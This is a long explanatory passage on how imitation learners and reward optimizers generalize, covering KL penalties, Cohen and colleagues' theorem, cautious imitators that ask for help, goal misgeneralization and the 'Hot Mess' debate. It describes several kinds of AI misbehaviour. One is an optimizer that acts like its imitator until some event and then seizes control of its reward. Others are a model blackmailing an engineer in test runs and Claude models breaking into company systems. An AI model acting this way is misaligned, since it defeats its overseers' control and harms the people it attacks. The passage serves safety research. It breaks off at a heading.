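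Armstrong designed the story to be neither clearly good nor clearly terrible. It takes the AI beyond its training in two ways. First, the stock price and the shareholders' benefit used to go together, but now the price is zero while the benefit may be high. People can try to work out whether the bears are worth more than the lost shares. Second, the story raises the question of whether anyone should make such bears, which people would find harder to answer. Armstrong says he would need to know more about whether the bears can suffer and what they want, and that he could decide either way. Because the question is underdefined, even a reward that perfectly captured people's existing values might not determine the answer.

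An AI trained to imitate chief executives would be very unlikely to propose the bears, because no executive has done anything like it. An imitator mostly faces new situations that it didn't create, so it would have to deal with the bears only if a competitor started making them. A reward optimizer also creates new situations, because it searches possible plans for high scores, and some of the highest are likely to belong to plans that nobody has thought about, where the reward is least reliable.

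This defense of imitation is incomplete. Imitators also get into unfamiliar situations through their own mistakes, and human executives sometimes invent strange products. Armstrong adds that a superintelligent AI would have to make such judgments even if it never sought out odd plans. It could foresee that a job candidate would spend their salary on making the bears, and would have to decide whether to avoid hiring them.

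### Treating a reward as evidence

If a reward is reliable only in situations like those its designers had in mind, a system could treat it as evidence of what they wanted instead of as a final definition. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a robot that has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Its designer expects only grass and dirt, so she doesn't think about lava, which the robot later encounters.

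The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the settings they considered:

$$P(\text{stated reward} \mid \text{intended reward}) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

Here $V$ is how much of the intended reward a robot would earn, on average, by following the stated reward in the designer's original setting, and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at choosing a stated reward that makes $V$ high. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely intended rewards from the stated one. Since the original setting had no lava, rewards that penalize lava and rewards that ignore it explain the designer's choice equally well, so the robot remains uncertain about whether she wants it to avoid lava.

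The robot also needs a cautious way to use that uncertainty. Suppose it thinks that crossing lava might be worth 4, 0 or −10, with equal odds. The direct path loses 5 points for its steps and crosses one square of lava, while the path around loses 9. The direct path scores better on average, at −7, but −15 in the worst case, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around. A car that planned this way would also stop at the dark traffic light, because driving through scores −10 under one of the two rules that fit the motorist's records, while stopping scores −1 under both.

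In simulations, these robots avoided lava much more reliably than robots that took the reward literally, even without a built-in way to identify lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the stated reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into grass, dirt or target. The literal robots could end up in lava that the classifier had labeled as the target. The cautious robots had to reason from the classifier's labels instead of the raw observations, which made it harder to infer which rewards fit the designer's choice and how uncertain to be about them.

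Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot this cautious would also avoid a giant pot of gold if its designer hadn't mentioned one. It would presumably never cure malaria by a method its designers hadn't considered, so it gives up much of what made rewards attractive. Planning for the worst case also requires a baseline to compare each plan with. The baseline that worked best was the robot's typical experience in its original setting, so when unsure, the robot tried to stay close to familiar behavior. This doesn't help when every option is unfamiliar. If a message arrived from another civilization, for example, ignoring it might be a disaster too.

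The robot could ask its designer about the lava. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong recommends both being cautious and asking questions. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of an AI trained on pictures in which smiling people are always captioned "happy". If the AI becomes able to edit the captions, it should notice that a picture can now have a smile or the caption without the other, and consider a separate reward for each.

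Asking people about their values works less well as the AI gets better at predicting their answers. Shareholders might welcome "a loyal companion that helps you online" but reject "a creature grown from human brain tissue", even if both describe the same thing. An AI that can predict this can choose its own reward by how it words the question. Armstrong suggests training it on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but he expects that a powerful enough AI could still get any answer without breaking any rule it has learned. At that point, he thinks, people have nothing more to teach it, and it will have to extend their values by its own judgment.

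### The reward inside an imitator

A result from 2025 makes the line between imitation and rewards less sharp. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that supervised fine-tuning is mathematically equivalent to a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. The proof covers text generation in which later tokens count as much as earlier ones and nothing further constrains the reward. Under these conditions, a fine-tuned model's probabilities satisfy

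$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V$ measures how good a situation is, counting what is likely to follow. This is a reward plus a shaping term, as in Fu and colleagues' equation. A model that has only ever copied examples has therefore also learned a score for every token it might write.

Li, Vu and colleagues used this score to train models further by reinforcement learning, with no new questions or examples. They first subtracted the log-probabilities of a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning, to measure what the model had gained from the examples. When they changed a correct wage calculation to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, the wrong digit got a low score. Across four models and three sets of questions, GPT-4o preferred the further-trained model's answers to the original model's 55 to 67 percent of the time.

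So an imitator, like a reward optimizer, has a reward. But this hidden reward comes from the same demonstrations and network as the imitator's behavior, so it adds no information about situations the demonstrations leave out. It also scores actions, and Fu and colleagues found that rewards of this kind mostly encouraged learners to repeat the expert's old route, even when a wall blocked it.

Razin and colleagues provide some evidence about how such hidden rewards extend to new situations, although they trained theirs on preferences rather than on demonstrations. Rewards based on a language model's probabilities did worse than separate reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, because the probability-based rewards relied more on the exact words. On new subjects, such as mathematics and code, the probability-based rewards did as well or better.

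The remaining difference between imitation and reinforcement learning is how they use the reward. An imitator picks each token about as often as its demonstrators would, so it rarely writes something they would find bizarre. When reinforcement learning maximizes the same hidden reward, the model starts to favor whatever text scores highest, even if no demonstrator would have written it.

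## Reward optimizers held close to an imitator

Reinforcement learning can push a model toward text that no demonstrator would write, so developers often penalize the model for departing from an imitator. The imitator is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. If rewards generalize further than behavior does, this penalty might produce a system that finds new cures for malaria but still avoids what people would never do. It can work only if the frozen copy predicts well what people would do in situations its training data never covered.

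### What the penalty does

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe this kind of training with a formula that, slightly simplified, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen imitator, $y$ is a response to the prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty on the KL divergence, $D$. The penalty is included because a policy that maximizes only an inferred reward may exploit that reward's errors (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

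To see what the divergence measures, suppose an imitator at a dark traffic light stops 99 percent of the time and drives through 1 percent of the time. If the optimizer drives through half the time, its divergence from the imitator is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.6 \text{ nats}$$

If it always drives through, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) In general, a budget of *k* nats lets an optimizer always do something that the imitator would do once in $e^k$ times. For 10 nats, that is about once in 22,000 times.

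The best policy under this goal is a reweighted version of the imitator, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the earlier example of 1,000 plans that people choose equally often, in which a reward model mistakenly gives a disaster a score of 2. If the other scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an optimizer with $\beta = 1$ picks the disaster about 4 times in 1,000, instead of every time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it picks the disaster more than 99 percent of the time. The penalty has to be strong compared with the error, and developers don't know how large the error is.

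If the imitator gives a response zero probability, the optimizer does too. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token some probability, so even a bizarre response is extremely unlikely rather than impossible.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, said that all cutting-edge language models were trained with such a penalty. Practice has since varied more. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls dropping the penalty common practice and reports that doing so did not lead to over-optimization. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that a weak penalty or none can work better in some subjects, such as mathematics. A program can check a mathematical answer, which leaves less to exploit than a reward inferred from people. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty but periodically replaced the frozen copy with a more recent version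 of the model, so the penalty no longer limited how far the model could move from the original imitator.

Some penalties also do less than developers intend. Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible response, so training relies on estimates. Shah and colleagues show that one way of including the estimate does not, on average, move the model toward the imitator, and that it sometimes made training unstable.

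### Human until something new happens

The penalty measures how far the optimizer is from the imitator, which can be very different from how far it is from the demonstrator, the distance people care about. Suppose the real motorist never drives through a dark light, and the imitator gives that a probability of 1 percent. By the measure that imitation training minimizes, the imitator is an excellent copy, only 0.01 nats from her. An optimizer that also drives through 1 percent of the time is zero nats from the imitator, but the penalty's formula would put it infinitely far from the motorist.

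Cohen and colleagues proved that this problem is severe for a Bayesian imitator in new situations. Such an imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, each with a weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. In the theorem, the list contains every policy a computer program could carry out, and each extra bit of program length halves the starting weight. This is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff formalized in the 1960s. No computer can run it exactly, but it is a standard model of ideal reasoning that favors simple explanations.

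Any hypothesis about how people act has a variant that predicts the same behavior until some event *E* happens, then predicts whatever actions get the most reward. *E* can be anything that hasn't happened yet. The variant's program also has to describe *E* and the reward, and it needs a routine that searches for high-scoring plans. If these additions take $\Delta$ bits, the variant starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.

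No record can change that ratio before *E* occurs, because until then both hypotheses make exactly the same predictions. Every hypothesis on the list has a twisted twin, so when *E* arrives, the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. They all predict the same reward-maximizing behavior, $\pi^*$. The imitator, $\xi$, therefore gives any course of action after *E* at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi^*$ gives it, and so

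$$D(\pi^* \,\|\, \xi) \le \Delta \text{ bits}$$

If $\Delta$ is 30, for example, the twins hold about a billionth of the weight, and switching to pure reward maximization uses at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats. This is the total for the rest of the agent's life, however many more actions it takes.

The penalty stops growing because the imitator treats the agent's own actions as evidence about whom it is imitating. Suppose the ordinary hypotheses assign each of the agent's actions a probability of 1/2, while the twins assign it a probability of 1. Each action then doubles the odds in favor of the twins. After 30 actions the odds are about even, and after 40 they are about 1,000 to 1. From then on, the imitator assigns reward-maximizing actions a probability close to 1, so continuing to take them adds almost nothing to the penalty.

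The bound is the same whatever the demonstrators were like, even if no human would ever behave in that way. This doesn't make the imitator dangerous by itself, since sampling from it would follow a twin only about once in a billion times. That is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view that a pure imitator is probably safe. But a reward optimizer searches for exactly the behavior that the twins predict.

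The theorem is alarming only if getting near-maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that acts in the real world and could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of whatever sets it. If nothing forced it to hurry, it could behave like the imitator until *E*, using almost none of its permitted divergence, then use the rest to switch to pursuing reward. It would also have to be capable enough to find such a plan.

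KL divergence is still a better restraint than some alternatives, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 1 percent on this distance would let the optimizer move 1 percent of its probability to an action that the demonstrator would never take, even if the imitator were a perfect copy.

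### Why more data helps so slowly

More records rule out a twin only if they include its event. Once people have lived through *E* and carried on as usual, the hypotheses that predicted a switch at *E* lose their weight. The optimizer then needs a different event, and the only change is that the simplest one left may take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of a person's life with the simplest in the second month.

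They proved that the description length of the simplest event that has not yet happened eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, including the logarithm of the amount of data. Even with logarithmic growth, a thousand times more data would add only about 10 bits, or 7 nats, to the budget developers could safely allow.

The proof uses the passage of time as its source of new events. Reaching step one trillion, for example, is an event that takes few bits to describe because the number is round. However long the records are, some later step also has a short description. That step might be so far off that the agent never reaches it, so this part of the argument is weaker for a system with a short working life. But new events also happen in the ordinary world. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets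 and still encounter unprecedented road conditions all the time.

Nobody knows how large $\Delta$ would be for a real system, and the 30 bits above are only an illustration. One term in $\Delta$ depends on the imitator's predictions so far, and Cohen and colleagues say this term is hard to interpret.

### The teacher that said nothing

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student. The base version only predicts text. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to.

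The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once an agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to change its behavior, and a penalty large enough to do so kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a hard limit into the agent of 10 or 20 nats in total for each 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. A silent exchange uses very few tokens, so many of them fit into one conversation. The agents also changed from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, they could not guarantee silence, but they used nearly all their budget to make it more likely.

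Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. After several blank turns, Mixtral itself became more likely to produce another, much as the language models that had made mistakes in a running total went on to make more. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit on total divergence, the share of blank turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. A developer who watched only the average divergence per token would have seen it fall and might have concluded that the agents were becoming more like Mixtral.

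Ten nats corresponds to one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents were further from the people who wrote the data than from the model that imitated those people.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

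| Comparison | Judged the first teacher better, % | Judged the first more complex or unpredictable, % |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | 85 | 71 |
| Untrained Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | 89 | 96 |
| 10-nat agents against the 20-nat agents | 82 | 86 |

The experiment confirms that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple, unhumanlike pattern on a small budget, and that continuing the pattern uses little more of that budget. It does not confirm that reward maximization is simple to describe, which the theorem requires, because silence is simple whether or not it earns a reward. The agents also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and Mixtral isn't a Bayesian reasoner that considers every possible program. There were only seven agents, and the researchers discarded one because it had not learned to earn much reward.

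Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral and their training process were too weak to test the theory directly. They argue that the theory still deserves to be taken seriously because Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If an optimizer can exploit that kind of reasoning, making real imitators more careful and open-minded may not prevent the problem.

### An imitator that asks for help

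Their proposed fix comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, in which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action. It keeps only the plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator lets the demonstrator choose.

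At the dark light, one plausible hypothesis might have the motorist stopping 90 percent of the time and driving through 10 percent, while another has her stopping 20 percent and driving through 80 percent. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it stops 20 percent of the time, drives through 10 percent, and asks the remaining 70 percent. If we add a twisted hypothesis on which she always drives through, the minimum for stopping falls to zero, so the imitator asks 90 percent of the time and still drives through only 10 percent. The extra hypothesis would have made driving through more likely under an ordinary Bayesian average, but because the imitator uses the minimum, a bad hypothesis can only make it ask more often.

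If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy $\pi$ therefore satisfies

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \text{demonstrator}) \le D(\pi \,\|\, \text{cautious imitator})$$

An optimizer within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the actual person, so it won't do anything she would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do." When the limit leaves the optimizer with no acceptable action, it has to ask for help too.

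The setting $\alpha$ controls the caution. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If the true demonstrator starts with a weight of one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a billion, it stays plausible forever with at least 99.9 percent probability. But developers would have to guess that starting weight, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general advice on how.

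In one example of the design, an imitator learns from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about how the agent chooses. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit in any run.

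The general theorem is much weaker. It puts a finite limit on the sum of the cubes of the probability of asking, which implies that this probability shrinks over time. With two actions and the weights above, the limit is about $5 \times 10^{34}$, which is too large to usefully restrict how often a real system would interrupt people.

When Cohen presented the design in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), Paul Christiano raised a similar concern about hypotheses that predict the human well until a moment when a wrong prediction would do great damage. If models of a person are a trillion bits long, he wrote, he would not be surprised if the correct one needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. The number of questions might then grow in proportion to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Nobody has measured these lengths, but Cohen guessed that the treacherous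 hypothesis is, if anything, longer, because it has to compute both what the human would do and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can produce a longer one and run it.

The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be on the list from the start. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They think a close approximation might be enough, but they haven't proved it.

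There is no practical version of this imitator. Developers train one network at a time, and Christiano thought that efficient learning methods would probably keep to one hypothesis most of the time. Developers could instead train several networks separately, use them in place of the list of hypotheses, and have the imitator ask a question when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities. A commenter on Cohen's post, evhub, expected networks trained by the same basic process to behave very similarly. If so, they could all make the same mistake, and the imitator would not ask because they agreed.

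*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proposes a simpler method: asking for help whenever a situation is far from anything seen before. This avoids keeping a list of hypotheses, but it needs a good measure of distance, since a dark traffic light looks almost the same as a working one.

Staying close to a person also limits what the optimizer can achieve. Suppose a Go program's best moves are ones that a strong human would choose one time in ten. Playing 100 of them requires a divergence from the human of 100 × ln 10, or about 230 nats. A limit that high would also allow a single act that the demonstrator would perform once in $10^{100}$ times, so the cautious imitator would reliably block only what the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues aim for "decently-superhuman" performance that avoids catastrophe, and they accept that their method may hold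 back a more capable system.

### Help from someone who is also new to the situation

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can consult a human mentor and can't undo its worst mistakes. They prove that, in general, such a learner must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, the learner can ask less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

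Like DAgger's guarantee, this one only compares the learner with a person, so it offers little protection when that person is guessing too. Asking the person still prevents the errors an AI makes when it extrapolates human behavior, including those that optimization would favor.

When an AI asks an astronomer about a message from another civilization, she also gets to make the decision herself, and she is warned that the AI's plausible models of her predict different answers. She can consult other people, take a year to decide, or refuse to decide alone. An imitator that guessed her answer would have given her neither the decision nor the warning. Where the answer is simply up to people, as with how a model should treat its replacement, asking them settles the question.

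All this assumes that asking is safe. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a way to reduce the number of questions. She made the same assumption and wrote that it "can and should be questioned." Christiano asked whether many AI systems might stop and defer to people at the same moment. The astronomer's AI can probably wait, since a reply would take decades to arrive anyway, but a car approaching a dark crossing has only a few seconds. If the power cut covers a whole city, thousands of cars will ask for help at the same time.

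## How badly each kind of learner fails

If a city's traffic lights go dark and nobody answers the self-driving cars' requests for help in time, each car has to act on its own, and some will get it wrong. One might annoy other drivers by stopping in its lane for no reason, while another might drive into crossing traffic, which may kill someone. A test that only counts failures gives both cars the same score.

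Comparisons of imitators and reward optimizers often run together two measures, how often a learner fails in unfamiliar situations and how much harm a failure does. Both matter for the expected harm:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{failure}) \times \text{average harm per failure}$$

Suppose an imitator fails at 40 percent of its attempts to put away dishes, and each failure breaks a one-dollar plate. A reward optimizer fails 20 percent of the time and usually also breaks one plate, but one in 1,000 of its failures does $10,000 of damage. Its average failure costs about $11, so its expected cost is $2.20 per attempt, compared with 40 cents for the imitator. A test of 300 attempts would have about a 6 percent chance of including one of the expensive failures, so the reward optimizer would probably look better.

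### Counting failures

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of how often the two learners fail in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts images, some supervised fine-tuning on each task. They then continued training from that point with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

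One task was a card game where the goal is to make 24. Picture cards counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was finding the way through city streets. In training the model gave compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it used commands such as "slightly left". Other tests changed only the images, such as the city or the color of the suits.

| Change from training | Before further training, % | After more imitation, % | After reinforcement learning, % |
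|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text only | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, with images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text only | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The rows on direction words count single steps, which are easier to get right than whole routes. More imitation made the model worse in every test, and reinforcement learning made it better. Part of the benefit seems to come from practice at fixing mistakes. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each answer and let the model try again. On the same computing budget, accuracy on the new card values rose by 6 points with up to ten checks per problem, but by only half a point with one check.

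Lin and colleagues replied that varied prompts and written reasoning let imitators match or beat reinforcement learning on similar tasks. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, identified another unfairness in such comparisons. Reinforcement learning typically gives a model many attempts at each problem, while an imitator gets one worked solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other sets of reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation with one solution per problem scored lower than 43.8. When the imitator got about 138,000 solutions, one for each attempt the reinforcement learner had made, it generalized about as well. Most of those solutions had wrong final answers, but including the wrong ones helped, perhaps because many of their steps were right.

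The best imitator did better than the reinforcement learner, but 90 percent of the imitator's examples came from that learner. Imitation can evidently pass on the ability to generalize once another system has it, but the experiment doesn't show that copying people would work as well. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) similarly concludes that an imitator's ability to generalize depends on its data, its training procedure and the strength of the original model.

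The gap between imitation and reward training can be small even for new combinations of familiar parts. In Fu and Liu (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, models learned commands such as "run and turn left" and then had to carry out new ones such as "jump twice and turn left". A reward for exactly correct answers raised a Llama model's accuracy by 2 to 3 points on most tests. On commands that required longer answers than those in training, accuracy rose more, from 11.9 to 18.5 percent. When the models could submit several answers, imitation and reward training did about equally well. So the model trained by imitation could often produce the right answer, but it tended to put a familiar pattern first.

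### A robot arm that doesn't notice it has missed

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in a container. The arm ran on OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. The imitator copied a motion-planning program, and its success rate stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations. The reinforcement learner received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it in the container.

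In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) report that reinforcement learning succeeded about 75 percent of the time in tests unlike the training, and imitation about 55 percent. When they repeated the experiment, they trained a better imitator with only 2,000 demonstrations and by stopping early, but it still did worse than the reinforcement learner.

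| Test | Imitator, % successful | Reinforcement learner, % successful |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions like those in training | 82 | 92 |
| Changed appearance, such as a new table | 74 | 76 |
| New objects, containers or instructions | 60 | 75 |
| Changed positions, including objects that move mid-task | 46 | 82 |
| Average of all unfamiliar tests | 62 | 77 |

Most of the gap between the imitator and the reinforcement learner comes from changed positions, and Liu and colleagues saw why when they watched the arm. After a failed grasp, the imitator carried on as if it had the object. With one unfamiliar object, it kept trying to grasp something it was already holding. The reinforcement learner had missed many times in practice, so it had learned to try again. The imitator had the same problem as the racing kart, because the motion planner's demonstrations contained hardly any recoveries. Asking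 the planner what to do after a miss, as in DAgger, might have closed much of the gap. When only the scene's appearance changed, practice gave almost no advantage.

Poyarkov and colleagues also combined the two methods. Early in training, they penalized the reinforcement learner for departing from the imitator, then phased the penalty out. This version matched the 77 percent average after half as much practice, so the imitator was a useful guide even though it failed more often.

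### All of these rewards were correct

The reward was correct in all of these tests. A program can check whether an equation makes 24, and a simulator can check whether an object is in the container. The results show that a system with the correct reward often fails less than an imitator, but not that a system with a reward inferred from people would also fail less.

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain one way such a reward can go wrong. Someone who loses a chess game may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well. In general, behavior depends on both a reward *R* and a way of planning *p*:

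$$\pi = p(R)$$

Many different pairs of *p* and *R* produce the same behavior $\pi$. Neither preferring the simplest pair nor watching the person for longer reliably finds the right one, so researchers have to assume something about how people make mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the system may treat a mistake as a goal. For example, it could conclude from someone's sleepless nights that she wants to look at her phone at 3 a.m., and get very good at sending notifications she will open.

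An inferred reward can also fail more often than imitation. In the experiment with harmful medical advice, reward models favored harmful answers to new questions more often than language models trained to copy the same advice did.

### The coin at the end of the level

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Lauro Langosco and other researchers gave the standard demonstration in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning on many randomly generated levels and rewarded it only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end.

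The researchers then moved the coin. The agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level. This is goal misgeneralization, as with the car that learned to slow down for speed cameras instead of schools. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

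An agent that falls into a pit and an agent that pursues the wrong goal both fail to get the coin, so a count of failures treats them alike. Neither failure matters in a game. In the real world, the first agent has stopped acting, while the second is still pursuing something its developers didn't choose. The robot arm's best skill, recovering from setbacks, would make the second failure worse, because a robot with the wrong goal may treat a person trying to stop it as another setback.

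Imitators can learn the wrong goal too. A system that copied an expert CoinRun player could also learn "go to the right", because the expert always went there. Fine-tuning on examples can even shift a model's apparent aims on subjects the examples never mention. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a model trained on insecure code praises dictators. Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets results, so it tends to make a system more competent at reaching its goal, even when the goal is wrong.

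Newer examples come from language models, and most are harmless. The card-playing models that kept counting kings as 10 did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong rule. Chu and colleagues found that if they fine-tuned a model for too long, reinforcement learning could no longer correct it, and it kept going back to the old rule.

The 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems were more serious, and they may belong here. In a typical security exercise, the model is allowed to attack every computer it can reach, so "find the hidden information" and "find it without attacking strangers" would earn the same reward. This is only a possible explanation, but the harm clearly depended on competence, since a model that was bad at hacking would not have got in.

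### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The CoinRun agent failed in the same way again and again, but many AI failures seem more random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error in two:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by error. It is 0 if every attempt goes wrong in the same way, and close to 1 if almost all of the error comes from variance.

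For software tasks, each answer has to pass a set of automated tests. If a model fails one of these tests in a fraction *q* of its attempts, the formula becomes

$$q = q^2 + q(1-q)$$

and the incoherence on that test is $1-q$. A test that the model fails in all 30 attempts scores 0, while one that it fails in 3 of 30 scores 0.9.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. In all of them, errors were less consistent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were clearly less consistent in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate. This doesn't entirely settle the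 cause, because a long argument may be able to reach more of the wrong answers than a short one, whoever makes it.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In one experiment, researchers trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The demonstrations were 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each. When the networks ran by themselves, increasing their size reduced bias much faster than variance. As size increased, they learned where the program was going before they could get there reliably. If imitators of people are similar, making them larger may give them a human's goals well before it makes them as steady as a human over a long task.

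Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for systems that developers train on the wrong objective. They don't think this problem meaningfully affected their own tasks. Where it does occur, they worry that it would become the main source of failure as models improve, because more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. The exception would cover a powerful system optimizing a badly inferred reward.

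### A disputed measure

RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the word "incoherence" is misleading. By this measure, a rock and a broken model that always gives the same answer are both perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost completely incoherent, but the score doesn't measure whether it could pursue a harmful goal. RobertM also thought the results on model size tended to go against the paper's emphasis. For example, incoherence fell as Google's Gemma 3 models got larger in four of five groups of questions.

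Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, answered that having the model with tiny bias "does seem like a much better position to be in". He expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. In another reply, the paper's side accepted several of the criticisms. They explained that the researchers had measured only whether errors agree across separate attempts, not whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

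That distinction greatly affects how much harm a failure does. Suppose a model blackmails an engineer in 20 percent of test runs and behaves well in the rest. Its incoherence on this test is 0.8, so most of the error counts as scatter. But in each run with blackmail, the model may follow a coherent plan from beginning to end. It would probably have acted differently in another run, but that doesn't make the engineer any safer.

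On long tasks, today's models don't fail in the same way each time, which is evidence against the idea that one fixed wrong goal causes most of their errors. But a particular failure could still be carried out competently.

### Could an imitator become a dangerous planner?

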